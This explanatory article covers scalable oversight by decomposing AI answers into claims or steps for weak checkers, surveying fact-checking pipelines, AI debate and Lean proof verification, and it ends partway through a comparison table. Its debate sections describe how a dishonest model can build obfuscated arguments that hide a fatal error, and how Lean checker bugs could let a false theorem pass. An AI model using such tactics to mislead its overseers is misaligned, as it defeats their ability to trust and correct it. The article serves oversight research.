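# Splitting AI answers into atomic claims or short steps so that weak checkers can verify them

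## What does it mean to split an answer for a weak checker?

Answer decomposition checks an AI model's answer by splitting it into small pieces and judging each one separately. In factual prose, such as a biography, the pieces are short statements that a checker compares with a trusted source. In a solution to a math or logic problem, they are the steps. The method belongs to scalable oversight, a field of AI safety research. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the field's question as whether an overseer with limited means can evaluate and steer a more capable system at much lower cost. It is unclear how much decomposition helps. Splitting an answer may expose its errors, or it may only move them to what the pieces leave out, how the pieces connect, or how the answer was split.

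The overseer here is a weak checker, meaning a person or model that must judge an answer it could not reliably have produced, for lack of skill, time or computing power. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) calls this role the "verifier", which can be a human or a weaker AI model facing a powerful model that nobody can simply trust. Weakness depends on the task, so a professor of mathematics who has one minute to check a long proof is a weak checker. Anyone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is also a weak checker, and this may be the most common case. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that once a system is in use, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

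### One answer as a list of claims

Suppose someone asks a chatbot who Marie Curie was, what she discovered, and how old she was when she received her second Nobel Prize. The chatbot replies:

> Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist, born in Warsaw in November 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband, Pierre, and with Henri Becquerel. In December 1908 she received a second Nobel Prize, this time in Chemistry. She was therefore 41 when she received it.

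The reply reads smoothly but gets the year of Curie's chemistry prize wrong. She received it in December 1911, when she was 44. This is a commission error, which means the answer contains something false or unsupported. The age in the last sentence is also wrong, but only because it follows from the wrong year. The reply also has an omission, which means it leaves out something needed. The question asked what Curie discovered, and the reply never mentions polonium or radium.

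Here is the same reply as atomic claims, short statements that each carry one fact a checker can judge true or false:

1. Marie Curie was a physicist.
2. Marie Curie was a chemist.
3. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
4. Marie Curie was born in November 1867.
5. Pierre Curie was Marie Curie's husband.
6. Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie.
7. Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Henri Becquerel.
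8. Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize was in Chemistry.
9. Marie Curie received her second Nobel Prize in December 1908.
10. Marie Curie was 41 when she received her second Nobel Prize.

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) sets four requirements for such a claim. The claim should be impossible to divide further without losing meaning, keep enough of the original to avoid ambiguity, be verifiable, and not depend on the surrounding text for its truth. The last requirement is why the list of claims repeats Curie's name where the reply has "she". Rewriting a claim so that it stands alone is called decontextualisation.

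These requirements still allow an answer to be split in different ways. *Molecular Facts* (2024) notes that recent research rarely defines an atomic fact rigorously, and gives the example of a sentence about an athlete who won a medal at a 1986 championship. A splitter could keep the sentence whole or make separate facts of the medal, the venue and the date. The Curie list could also be split more finely, by separating the month of her birth from the year, or less finely, by keeping date and place together.

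Once the list exists, it yields a score. Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are supported. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, gave the definition that much later work on fact-checking pipelines builds on. For an answer *y* with a set of claims *A*, and a chosen knowledge source *C*,

precision(*y*) = (number of claims in *A* that *C* supports) ÷ (number of claims in *A*).

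The Curie reply has eight supported claims out of ten, so its precision is 80%. Claims are checked against *C*, for instance Wikipedia, so errors and gaps in *C* carry over to the score. Every claim also has equal weight. The claim that Pierre was her husband counts as much as the age the user asked about, and the single mistake about the year makes two claims unsupported because the chatbot went on to use the wrong year.

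This calculation doesn't count the missing discoveries. Measuring those omissions requires factual recall, the share of the facts an answer should contain that it does contain, and so a second list, of the facts that should be there. Suppose a good reply to this user would include six facts: that Curie was a physicist, that she was a chemist, that she co-discovered polonium, that she co-discovered radium, that she received her second Nobel Prize in 1911, and that she was 44 at the time. The reply has two of the six, a recall of about 33%. Correcting the year and the age would raise precision to 100%, since all ten claims would be true, but recall to only 67%. A checker going down the corrected list would approve every claim, even though the answer would still lack a third of the facts it should include.

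A shorter reply widens the gap. "Marie Curie was a physicist" has perfect precision but a recall of one in six. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score higher on their measure without being more useful if it often declines to answer or writes fewer facts.

Checking an answer for omissions as well as errors requires a list of what a complete answer should contain. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds its lists from highly rated human answers on moderated forums or, where no human answer exists, from the pooled, verified claims of four strong models. It also discards questions with too many legitimate answers, such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo, because no complete list is possible. A weak checker is poorly equipped to do this work. It can check a claim by looking it up, but to notice an omission it must know what the answer should contain,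 which is close to being able to answer the question itself.

Checkers can also raise false alarms, marking a correct piece or a correct answer as wrong. Someone who reads that Curie was born in the Russian Empire, and does not know that Warsaw was then part of it, might strike out the third claim. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses two terms from complexity theory to distinguish the two kinds of failure. Completeness requires a helpful model to produce correct solutions and the verifier to accept them. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every incorrect solution, including those from a model trying to fool it. A false alarm is a failure of completeness, and a missed commission error is a failure of soundness. The corrected Curie reply does not fit neatly into either category, since every statement in it is true.

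### The same answer as steps

The last sentence of the reply differs from the others. The chatbot did not need to look up Curie's age, because it could work it out, and the word "therefore" marks the inference. That word has vanished from the list of claims. Setting out the reasoning as a solution brings it back:

1. Marie Curie was born in November 1867.
2. She received her second Nobel Prize in December 1908.
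3. Her birthday that year had already passed, so her age was 1908 − 1867.
4. 1908 − 1867 = 41, so she was 41.

A step is one move in an ordered solution. The main difference from a claim is that a step's correctness may depend on the steps before it. Two people could divide the ten claims at random, judge them in any order, and pool their verdicts with little loss. If they divided the steps that way, a person who received only the subtraction would find nothing wrong with it.

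*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but would not be if any one of them were removed. In the Curie solution, steps 1 and 2 are the premises of step 3, and step 3 is the only premise of step 4. Drawing an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it turns the solution into a graph that shows which later steps a mistake could affect.

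Claims can also depend on each other. If the chatbot had invented a third Nobel Prize and then described the ceremony, those details would be about an event that never happened. Min and colleagues label some claims that depend on an earlier unsupported one as irrelevant, rather than supported or not supported. Such dependence is the exception in a biography, but steps in a solution normally depend on earlier ones.

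It also raises the question, which a list of claims mostly avoids, of how to mark a sound step that rests on a false one. The arithmetic in step 4 is correct, but the result is wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues, who work on mathematical word problems, distinguish native errors, which arise within a step, from accumulation errors, where a step is valid in itself but has a faulty premise. If the wrong date in step 2 counts as a native error, steps 3 and 4 have accumulation errors. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, are stricter and count any step derived from a mistake as incorrect, as in a mathematics competition that gives no credit for errors carried forward. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) defines a logical step as correct if it follows from the previous steps, so the subtraction is correct and only the wrong date makes the solution incorrect.

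Others stop marking at the first incorrect step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, use human labels only up to that point. They reason that when a solution has no easily checked final answer, judging the whole solution amounts to finding its first mistake. Under the grading instructions in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), the checker skips whatever relies on the error but must still examine independent parts, such as the other cases in a proof by cases. Two studies can therefore count different numbers of wrong steps in the same solution without disagreeing about the mathematics.

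They would agree that the solution fails. A biography with one wrong date in ten claims is still mostly accurate, and an average describes it tolerably well. But if one step in ten is bad, a proof has not proved its theorem, even if the theorem happens to be true. Lightman and colleagues use a model to estimate the probability that each step is correct, then score the whole solution as the product of those probabilities, so one low probability lowers the whole score. If the four Curie steps received 0.99, 0.10, 0.95 and 0.99, their average would be about 0.76, but their product would be about 0.09.

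The all-or-nothing rule is also used outside mathematics. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes a method that checks generated text against a source document claim by claim, and flags the whole response if the source contradicts any claim more strongly than it supports it. This rule seems right for a summary of a patient's allergies but is probably too strict for a casual biography. The longer the list of claims, the more likely it is that a single false alarm will get a good answer flagged.

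The two forms also differ in whether a checker can notice an omission. If a proof by cases forgets a case, the final step, which asserts the result for all cases, no longer follows, so anyone who checks that step against its premises can see the gap. Pandit and colleagues accordingly give no credit for a statement that one thing follows from another when the support is insufficient. The Curie reply leaves out radium, but no sentence in it depends on radium, so a reader can check every link without noticing the omission.

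### Who does the cutting

The decomposer is whoever or whatever divides the answer. One of the three candidates is the answering model, which can divide its answer as it writes. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on a new line, intending to change only the format of its solutions. With this approach, the model being checked decides where each step ends and how much reasoning goes into it.

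The checking system can also split the answer itself. Oukelmoun and colleagues built a system in which a language model extracts the claims and a much smaller classifier judges them. They instruct the language model to copy claims word for word because it could otherwise change them unnoticed. If it knew the date of Curie's chemistry prize, for example, it might write "December 1911" in the list, and the classifier would then approve a claim the chatbot never made. But verbatim copying is hard to combine with decontextualisation, which requires some rewriting.

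Finally, a third party can split the answer. In the human evaluation by Min and colleagues, a language model drafted the list of facts, human annotators revised it, and a different group of people checked each fact against Wikipedia.

### Why the form of an answer matters now

Models now produce work faster than people can read it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that a release this large exhausts the human attention mathematicians use to sort good work from bad. They call it industrial pollution, which is much harsher than their argument needs, because readers would be in short supply even if every manuscript were excellent. Software teams have a similar problem. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*,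 reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, though a company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) identifies no literature on extending human oversight to such volumes of output.

If checkers cannot have more time, we can still change the form of what they check. Kirchner and colleagues call reasoning legible when it is clear and easy to check. They measure legibility by how accurately people judge solutions when given 45 seconds for each.

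Formal proof is the extreme case of this idea. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for machine-checkable mathematics. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of a written version as 60,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities still certified the proof within about a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). This was possible because Lean breaks a proof into inferences so small that a program can check them without mathematical insight. One independently written checker accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

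Even there, one judgement did not reduce to small steps. Experts had to make sure that the formal statement really was the Riemann hypothesis, because a program can certify every step of a proof of the wrong theorem. They had done this earlier, when they vetted the statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results in the October manuscripts came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. There is no formal language for the Curie reply, or for most of what people ask chatbots for, so a fallible decomposer must choose the pieces and a fallible checker must judge them.

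## Why might pieces be easier to check than the whole?

Someone checking a long answer as a whole has to find the sentence that might be wrong and then judge it. Splitting removes the need to search, because the checker judges every claim separately. But it also adds the risk that the decomposer will lose the error before any checker sees it.

### The arithmetic of catching an error

Checking in pieces catches an error only if the error survives the splitting and the checker then notices it:

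P(caught) = P(survives the splitting) × P(noticed in its piece, if it survived).

An error carries over into the pieces if it makes at least one of them false. The decomposer can lose the error by dropping the claim, quietly correcting it, or wording it so vaguely that it becomes true.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An answer makes 30 claims, one of them false, and a checker who reads the whole answer finds the false claim 40% of the time. If splitting the answer preserves the error 90% of the time, and a checker who sees the false claim by itself rejects it 80% of the time, then splitting raises the chance of catching the error from 40% to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

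If checking claims one at a time raises the detection rate from 0.40 to 0.80, splitting catches more errors than checking the whole answer even with quite a bad decomposer, as long as more than half of the errors still appear in the claims it produces. If detection only rises to 0.44, losing one error in ten is enough to cancel the benefit.

False alarms are the larger problem. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims. An answer with 30 true claims then passes with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55, so the checker flags about 45% of fully correct answers. With 100 claims it would flag 87%. If only 10 in 100 of the 30-claim answers contain an error, the checker catches about 7 of them and also flags about 41 of the 90 correct ones. To keep false flags down to 5% of correct 30-claim answers, the checker could reject only about one true claim in 600. The damage depends on how flagged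 answers are handled. Discarding them all would be absurd at these rates, but rechecking one flagged claim takes little work.

A time limit can make checking pieces less effective than skimming the whole. The people who judged solutions for Kirchner and colleagues had 45 seconds for each, or five seconds a step for a nine-step solution. Suppose, to use another invented number, that judging a step properly takes 15 seconds. The checker then has time for only three of the nine steps and catches a single bad step about 27% of the time, even if no error is lost in the splitting. That is worse than the 40% assumed for skimming the whole solution. Under a fixed time limit, splitting therefore needs either several checkers to share the pieces or some way of sending one checker to the right piece.

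The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent, but real checkers repeat their mistakes. If a checker misses 20% of false claims at random, adding a second checker like it raises detection from 80% to 96%. If the misses instead come from a factual error that both checkers share, detection stays at 80%. Two copies of one model are probably closer to the second case. Correlation does help with false alarms, because wrong rejections that all stem from an error about one topic affect only the answers on that topic.

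### Hard judgements from easy ones

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives some reason to think a weak checker can do well. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, recall two classic results. The first, IP = PSPACE, shows that a verifier with modest computing time can check the outcome of any computation that fits in a modest amount of memory, even one that would take exponentially long to run, by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. The second, the PCP theorem, shows how to rewrite a solution in a special code so that a verifier who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a real chance of noticing that it is wrong. The code spreads any error across the whole text, so a spot check is likely to hit it.

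Ordinary answers aren't written in such a code. The theorems also require a precise mathematical definition of a correct answer, and they no longer hold once the verifier has to consult a black box, which it can query but not inspect. Human judgement is a black box in this sense, since no one can write out the rule a lawyer uses to decide whether a contract clause is clear.

A person can build a large judgement out of smaller ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method based on this idea. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of an AI model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. The paper's example is a choice between two designs for a transit system. The person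 asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each, and can then divide usefulness into routes, capacity and delays, so nobody has to take in an entire design at once. Factored checking applies the same arrangement to verification. Each checker sees one piece, and someone combines the verdicts.

The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues think this is realistic because the split need not be efficient and only has to help a little. Their experiments used five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network, and a hand-written program split the tasks instead of a person. The model learned these tasks almost as fast as it did from correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program per task, compared with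 tens of millions of examples for ordinary training. But the program always split correctly, so the survival rate was 1 by construction, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show whether people can decompose real tasks.

In factored checking, someone still has to judge every piece. Debate, which Irving and others proposed in 2018, saves most of that work by adding an opponent. In the version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one model writes out its complete reasoning. A second model flags one step as wrong and lists the earlier parts that step relies on. The judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is, so the judge can spend all 45 seconds on one step out of nine.

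One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One model leaves out a study it considers flawed and estimates that 75% of people would agree. If a second model objects, human raters look at that one study, and the first model wins if close to 75% of them agree. This only works for conclusions that can tolerate small errors in such estimates, such as a survey average. It doesn't work for whether an odd or even number of people said yes, because one mistaken answer reverses the result.

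Debate should also reduce false alarms, since the judge makes one judgement about an honest answer instead of thirty. If the judge's mistakes are random, the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest answer in the invented example falls from 45% to 2%. If they are predictable, a dishonest opponent will pick a step that the judge is likely to get wrong, and the average error rate will no longer be informative. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not settle what happens when the judge is reliably wrong about some questions. They also require the first model to write out an argument that a patient human could, in principle, check from beginning to end. For some of a model's knowledge, that argument may be far too long to write.

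### Errors that nobody can locate

Debate was meant to get around this limit. In its more ambitious, recursive form, the debaters split the claim, pick a part to dispute, split that part again, and continue until the disputed part is small enough for the judge to check. They never write out the full argument. This method demands a lot of the honest opponent, who has to know which part to pick.

Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call these obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which few of the argument's many steps are bad. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

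Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Fast tests can show that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no factor below some number X and none above. When challenged, the debater divides each range again. After enough rounds there might be a thousand ranges, and at least 998 of the claims about them would be true. The honest debater knows that the argument is wrong but can't identify a false claim without finding the factors, and much of modern cryptography depends on that being infeasible.

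Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. They worried more about the physics arguments. Their recipe for such an argument starts with any answer the debater has to defend. The debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and then does the same for the subclaim. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything, and does not need to know which.

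Honest arguments can be long and collapse if any step fails, so a judge can't simply distrust every argument of this kind. Barnes and Christiano set out two honest physics arguments that already had more than 20 steps each, though neither was complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about an individual step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable. A dishonest opponent can claim that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and this will sound much the same to the judge as an honest opponent's objection to a flawed argument.

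The evidence is a set of worked examples from one subject, with no measured success rate. Even so, I think it rules out the invented 0.8 as a general figure. How often a checker notices an error depends partly on how the answer was split, and a model that splits its own answer can do so in a way that makes its errors hard to see. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if random searching would probably have found a flaw. The argument must therefore be short enough to search thoroughly, or robust enough that it is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong.

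### Asking for probabilities instead

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing which model has to find the fault. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives them probabilities without trying to pick out the false one. The prover then chooses a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it in turn. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimate. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it named the direction correctly. It also gains points at the start if the estimator's initial view agrees with its answer.

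Suppose that one of 30 subclaims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 29 in 30 chance of being true but rules out all 30 being true together. Any subclaim the prover selects is almost certainly true, so the estimate is off by only one thirtieth. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one in 900. The prover therefore gets almost no reward for an argument that would have defeated an ordinary opponent. An honest prover does better because it can answer its own subclaims and point to any that the estimator has underrated.

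The result rests on several assumptions:

- The honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim it puts forward.
- It must have a stable way of splitting the claim. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for some small number ρ.
- Each round can contain only a few subclaims. The bound on the estimator's computation grows roughly eightfold with each one added, so 30 at once is out of the question and the prover would need several layers.
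- The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and does not promise the right result on any particular one.

Stability is the demanding condition. An early version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined it wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem, and a July 2026 revision corrected this. They need stability only so that true arguments can win. Without it, false arguments still lose on average, but some true ones also lose, which produces false alarms.

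A later paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), shows more clearly which arguments take more work to check. It considers a claim that holds if most published papers support it. If a debater says that two thirds of the papers do, and the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers on the debater's list must be wrongly listed, so ten random checks expose the lie about 94% of the time. If the debater says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one wrongly listed paper is enough to overturn it, and an opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. In the paper's new protocol, the opponent can object that an argument is too sensitive, and the debater who made it loses.

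This protocol works on each question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. It can require far less checking than a full search. With three layers of 99 subclaims, each layer like the two-thirds example, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, while a full search would require examining 970,299 claims at the bottom layer. But for a chain of 30 steps that must all hold, ρ is 30, and the protocol does no better than checking a step at random. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

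The reply to obfuscated arguments works well for conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, but it does little for long deductions. These results are also theorems about ideal players, and they treat the human's answer to the last small question as correct by definition.

### When every step is certain

A mathematical proof is the clearest example of a chain in which every step must hold. A human checker who wrongly rejected one correct line in a million would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of passing a correct proof of 17 million lines. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove their mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the others. Lean's checker does not have occasional lapses, so it is no more likely to reject a long correct proof than a short one.

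Proof checkers can have bugs. On 22 July, the developers of Lean (2026) fixed one that could let malicious code pass off a false theorem as proved, and six days later Lean needed a fix for a similar bug. A separately written checker did not have the second bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered that bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in the other checker. Even independent checkers can therefore fail on the same input. Both Lean bugs required deliberate trickery to exploit, and neither gives much reason to doubt ordinary proofs.

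Because detection is close to 1, nearly all the remaining risk lies in survival, meaning whether the formal statement still expresses what the mathematician meant. According to Lean's manual, the program cannot check this. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example using the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A faithful version states that some point of a non-empty set has a value at least as high as every other point's. If the formaliser forgets to require that the set is non-empty, the statement is false, and attempts to prove it will fail. If the formaliser swaps the order of "some" and "every", writing that for every point there is some point with a value at least as high, the statement is trivially true, because each point's value is at least as high as itself. Lean will accept a one-line proof of it, but that proof does not establish the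 original theorem.

Mistakes in formal statements are common enough to need managing. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 Lean statements led by Google DeepMind, reports 291 corrected cases in which the formal statement did not match the intended mathematics, and that count includes only the mistakes people have found. The maintainers look for more by having AI provers try to prove or disprove the statements, since an unexpected success usually reveals a bad formalisation. Some of the mistakes were in the original text. One of Paul Erdős's problems, for example, needed several extra conditions. The collection also provides statements that people vetted before anyone had a proof. OpenAI used one for its Navier–Stokes result, which left little room for the statement to change to fit what its model could prove.

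Models can help compare the formal and informal versions, though not reliably. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 197 cases from 18 Lean projects and asked whether the two versions matched. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time; calling every case a mismatch would have scored 56%. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the reference labels, and a person ruled only on the cases it was unsure about, so the two models may share some mistakes. Qiu and colleagues also describe a manuscript in OpenAI's collection that requires a two-dimensional object, a requirement missing from its Lean version. OpenAI documents this difference, but someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would not know about it.

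Outside mathematics, there is no agreed test for a faithful translation. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 works on formal methods and fact-checking and found none that formally specified how to put a claim into checkable form. Decontextualisation can establish who "she" refers to, but checking "unemployment fell" also requires a population, a period and a measure. Two careful people could choose these differently and reach opposite verdicts.

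## How is a long answer checked claim by claim?

Most systems that check ordinary prose go through the same six stages. They split the answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it stands alone, drop whatever nobody could verify, look for evidence, judge each claim against that evidence, and combine the verdicts. Suppose a chatbot's biography of Marie Curie contains this passage:

> During the First World War, Marie Curie fitted out vans with X-ray equipment for use near the front. Her daughter Irène helped to operate them. The vans were a miracle on wheels. She died in Paris in July 1934, of an illness brought on by radiation.

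A language model might split it into seven claims: that Curie fitted out the vans during the war, that they were for use near the front, that Irène helped to operate them, that they were a miracle on wheels, and that "she" died in Paris, died in July 1934, and died of an illness caused by radiation. The rewriting stage replaces "them" with "Marie Curie's X-ray vans" and "she" with "Marie Curie". The third stage removes the claim about a miracle because it is praise, not a fact. A search then finds support for five of the remaining six claims. It finds none for the claim that Curie died in Paris, because she died at a sanatorium in the French Alps. The last stage calculates a factual precision of five out of six, or 83%.

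If the statement about the miracle stays on the list, no source will support it, and precision drops to 71% although the passage is no less accurate. A mistake in rewriting the claims can be harder to spot. The last "she" could also refer to Irène, who died in Paris in 1956 of leukaemia that doctors linked to radiation. If the rewritten claims name Irène instead of her mother, the checker accepts the place and the illness but rejects the date. The score is still 83%, even though the checker has accepted the false claim and rejected a true one.

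### The first scores

The pipeline goes back to FActScore, with which Min and colleagues turned the factual precision of single answers into a score for a whole model *M*:

FActScore(*M*) = average of precision(*y*) over the answers *y* that *M* gives, leaving out refusals.

FActScore tested this method on biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, because biographies consist mostly of specific statements that can be checked against a source. Judging whole sentences would have been too coarse, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Freelancers labelled the facts for about $4 per biography, and where two of them labelled the same facts, they agreed on 88% to 96%. The share of facts that Wikipedia supported was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. These models are long out of date, so the scores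 don't show how accurate current models are.

FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source does not contradict itself. Neither assumption always held, even in biographies. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. A single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim in only 13 cases. Seven more required reading the whole page, often to establish that it never mentioned the supposed fact. Five claims were subjective, three had been mislabeled by the annotators, one was irrelevant, and one involved an inconsistency within Wikipedia.

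To avoid paying for human labels every time, Min and colleagues also built automatic checkers, and report an error rate below 2% for the best ones. That figure is the gap between a model's automatic score and its human score, not the share of claims the checker gets wrong. Flipping a coin for every claim would give each model a score of 50%, which misses InstructGPT's human score by 7.5 points and ChatGPT's by 8.3. One of the automatic checkers, a small language model that read retrieved Wikipedia passages, missed by 14.1 and 17.1 points. A coin can score better than a checker because wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out in an average. This may not matter to someone ranking models, but someone reading a single answer needs to know which claims are wrong, and this error rate doesn't measure how well a checker identifies them.

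### Wikipedia or the whole web

FActScore compares each claim with the Wikipedia page of the person the answer is about, so it can reject true claims. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly says that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore counts this as an error because Flaherty's page doesn't confirm it, although the film's page does.

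In 2024 Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind released SAFE, which uses Google Search instead. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each one to stand alone, discards those it considers irrelevant to the question, runs five searches for each remaining claim, and decides whether the results support it. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reported that SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts. SAFE was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. Wei and colleagues called such performance superhuman, but some experts questioned the word.

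If both sides were right whenever they agreed, these figures imply that SAFE was about 93% accurate and the humans at most 79%. But the 76% is only as reliable as the third judgement used to settle the disputes. The humans also had less evidence than SAFE. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) points out that Wei and colleagues evaluated SAFE only on FActScore's biographies, whose annotators had to rely on Wikipedia. An annotator who followed those instructions would have looked wrong whenever the web supported a claim that Wikipedia left out.

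Zhao and colleagues removed that handicap by letting three annotators use the whole internet to judge 786 facts from the same biography task. SAFE matched the annotators' majority verdict on 84.5% of the facts, automatic FActScore on 70%, and the team's own system, BAFE, on 89.3%. BAFE tries Wikipedia first and runs a single web search only for claims that Wikipedia does not support. SAFE took almost 29 minutes and cost 49 cents per answer when it processed claims one after another, compared with seven minutes and seven cents for BAFE. SAFE's 29 minutes would be of little use to a checker who is short of time, though processing claims in parallel would shorten the wait.

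A web search often fails to settle a claim. Song and colleagues gave annotators 320 claims with up to ten search results each. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted less than 3%, and left the rest unresolved. Their pipeline, VeriScore, labels both contradicted and unresolved claims "unsupported", so the label usually means that the search found too little evidence rather than evidence against the claim.

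Claims about connections are especially likely to end up there. One of their examples is that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that one solidified the other. Likewise, to verify that radiation brought on Curie's last illness, the checker needs a source that states the cause as well as the illness.

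Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, measured how reliable such verdicts are. Two of them labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on only 78% of the claims, so the task is hard for people too. On the claims where they agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Since about one rejection in three was a false alarm, a weak checker should treat rejected claims as places to look, not as errors.

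The choice of source can matter more than any other part of the pipeline. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote at length, and the models' ranking changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

### Which claims count

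FActScore and SAFE treat almost everything in an answer as a claim. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" from one text. From another, about a museum on Saint Helena, it extracted four overlapping claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The first two are easy points, and anyone who disputes the museum's ranking has to reject both of the others. SAFE's relevance check is supposed to remove irrelevant material, but Song and colleagues found that it also removed verifiable claims.

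VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which it defines as descriptions of a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. It skips opinions, advice and fiction. The language model processes the answer one sentence at a time, along with up to three sentences before and one after, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts claims. Three raters compared its lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. However, they were asked to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce, and a list can contain little unverifiable content because it leaves a lot out.

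Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, measured what claim extractors leave out. They broke the sentences of 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot into small pieces of information and had a language model mark each piece as verifiable or not. They then checked which pieces appeared in the extracted claims, and whether each claim followed from the original text. One of the extractors they tested, Claimify, was their own.

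| Extractor | Verifiable pieces captured | Unverifiable pieces kept out | Claims that follow from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% | 96.6% |
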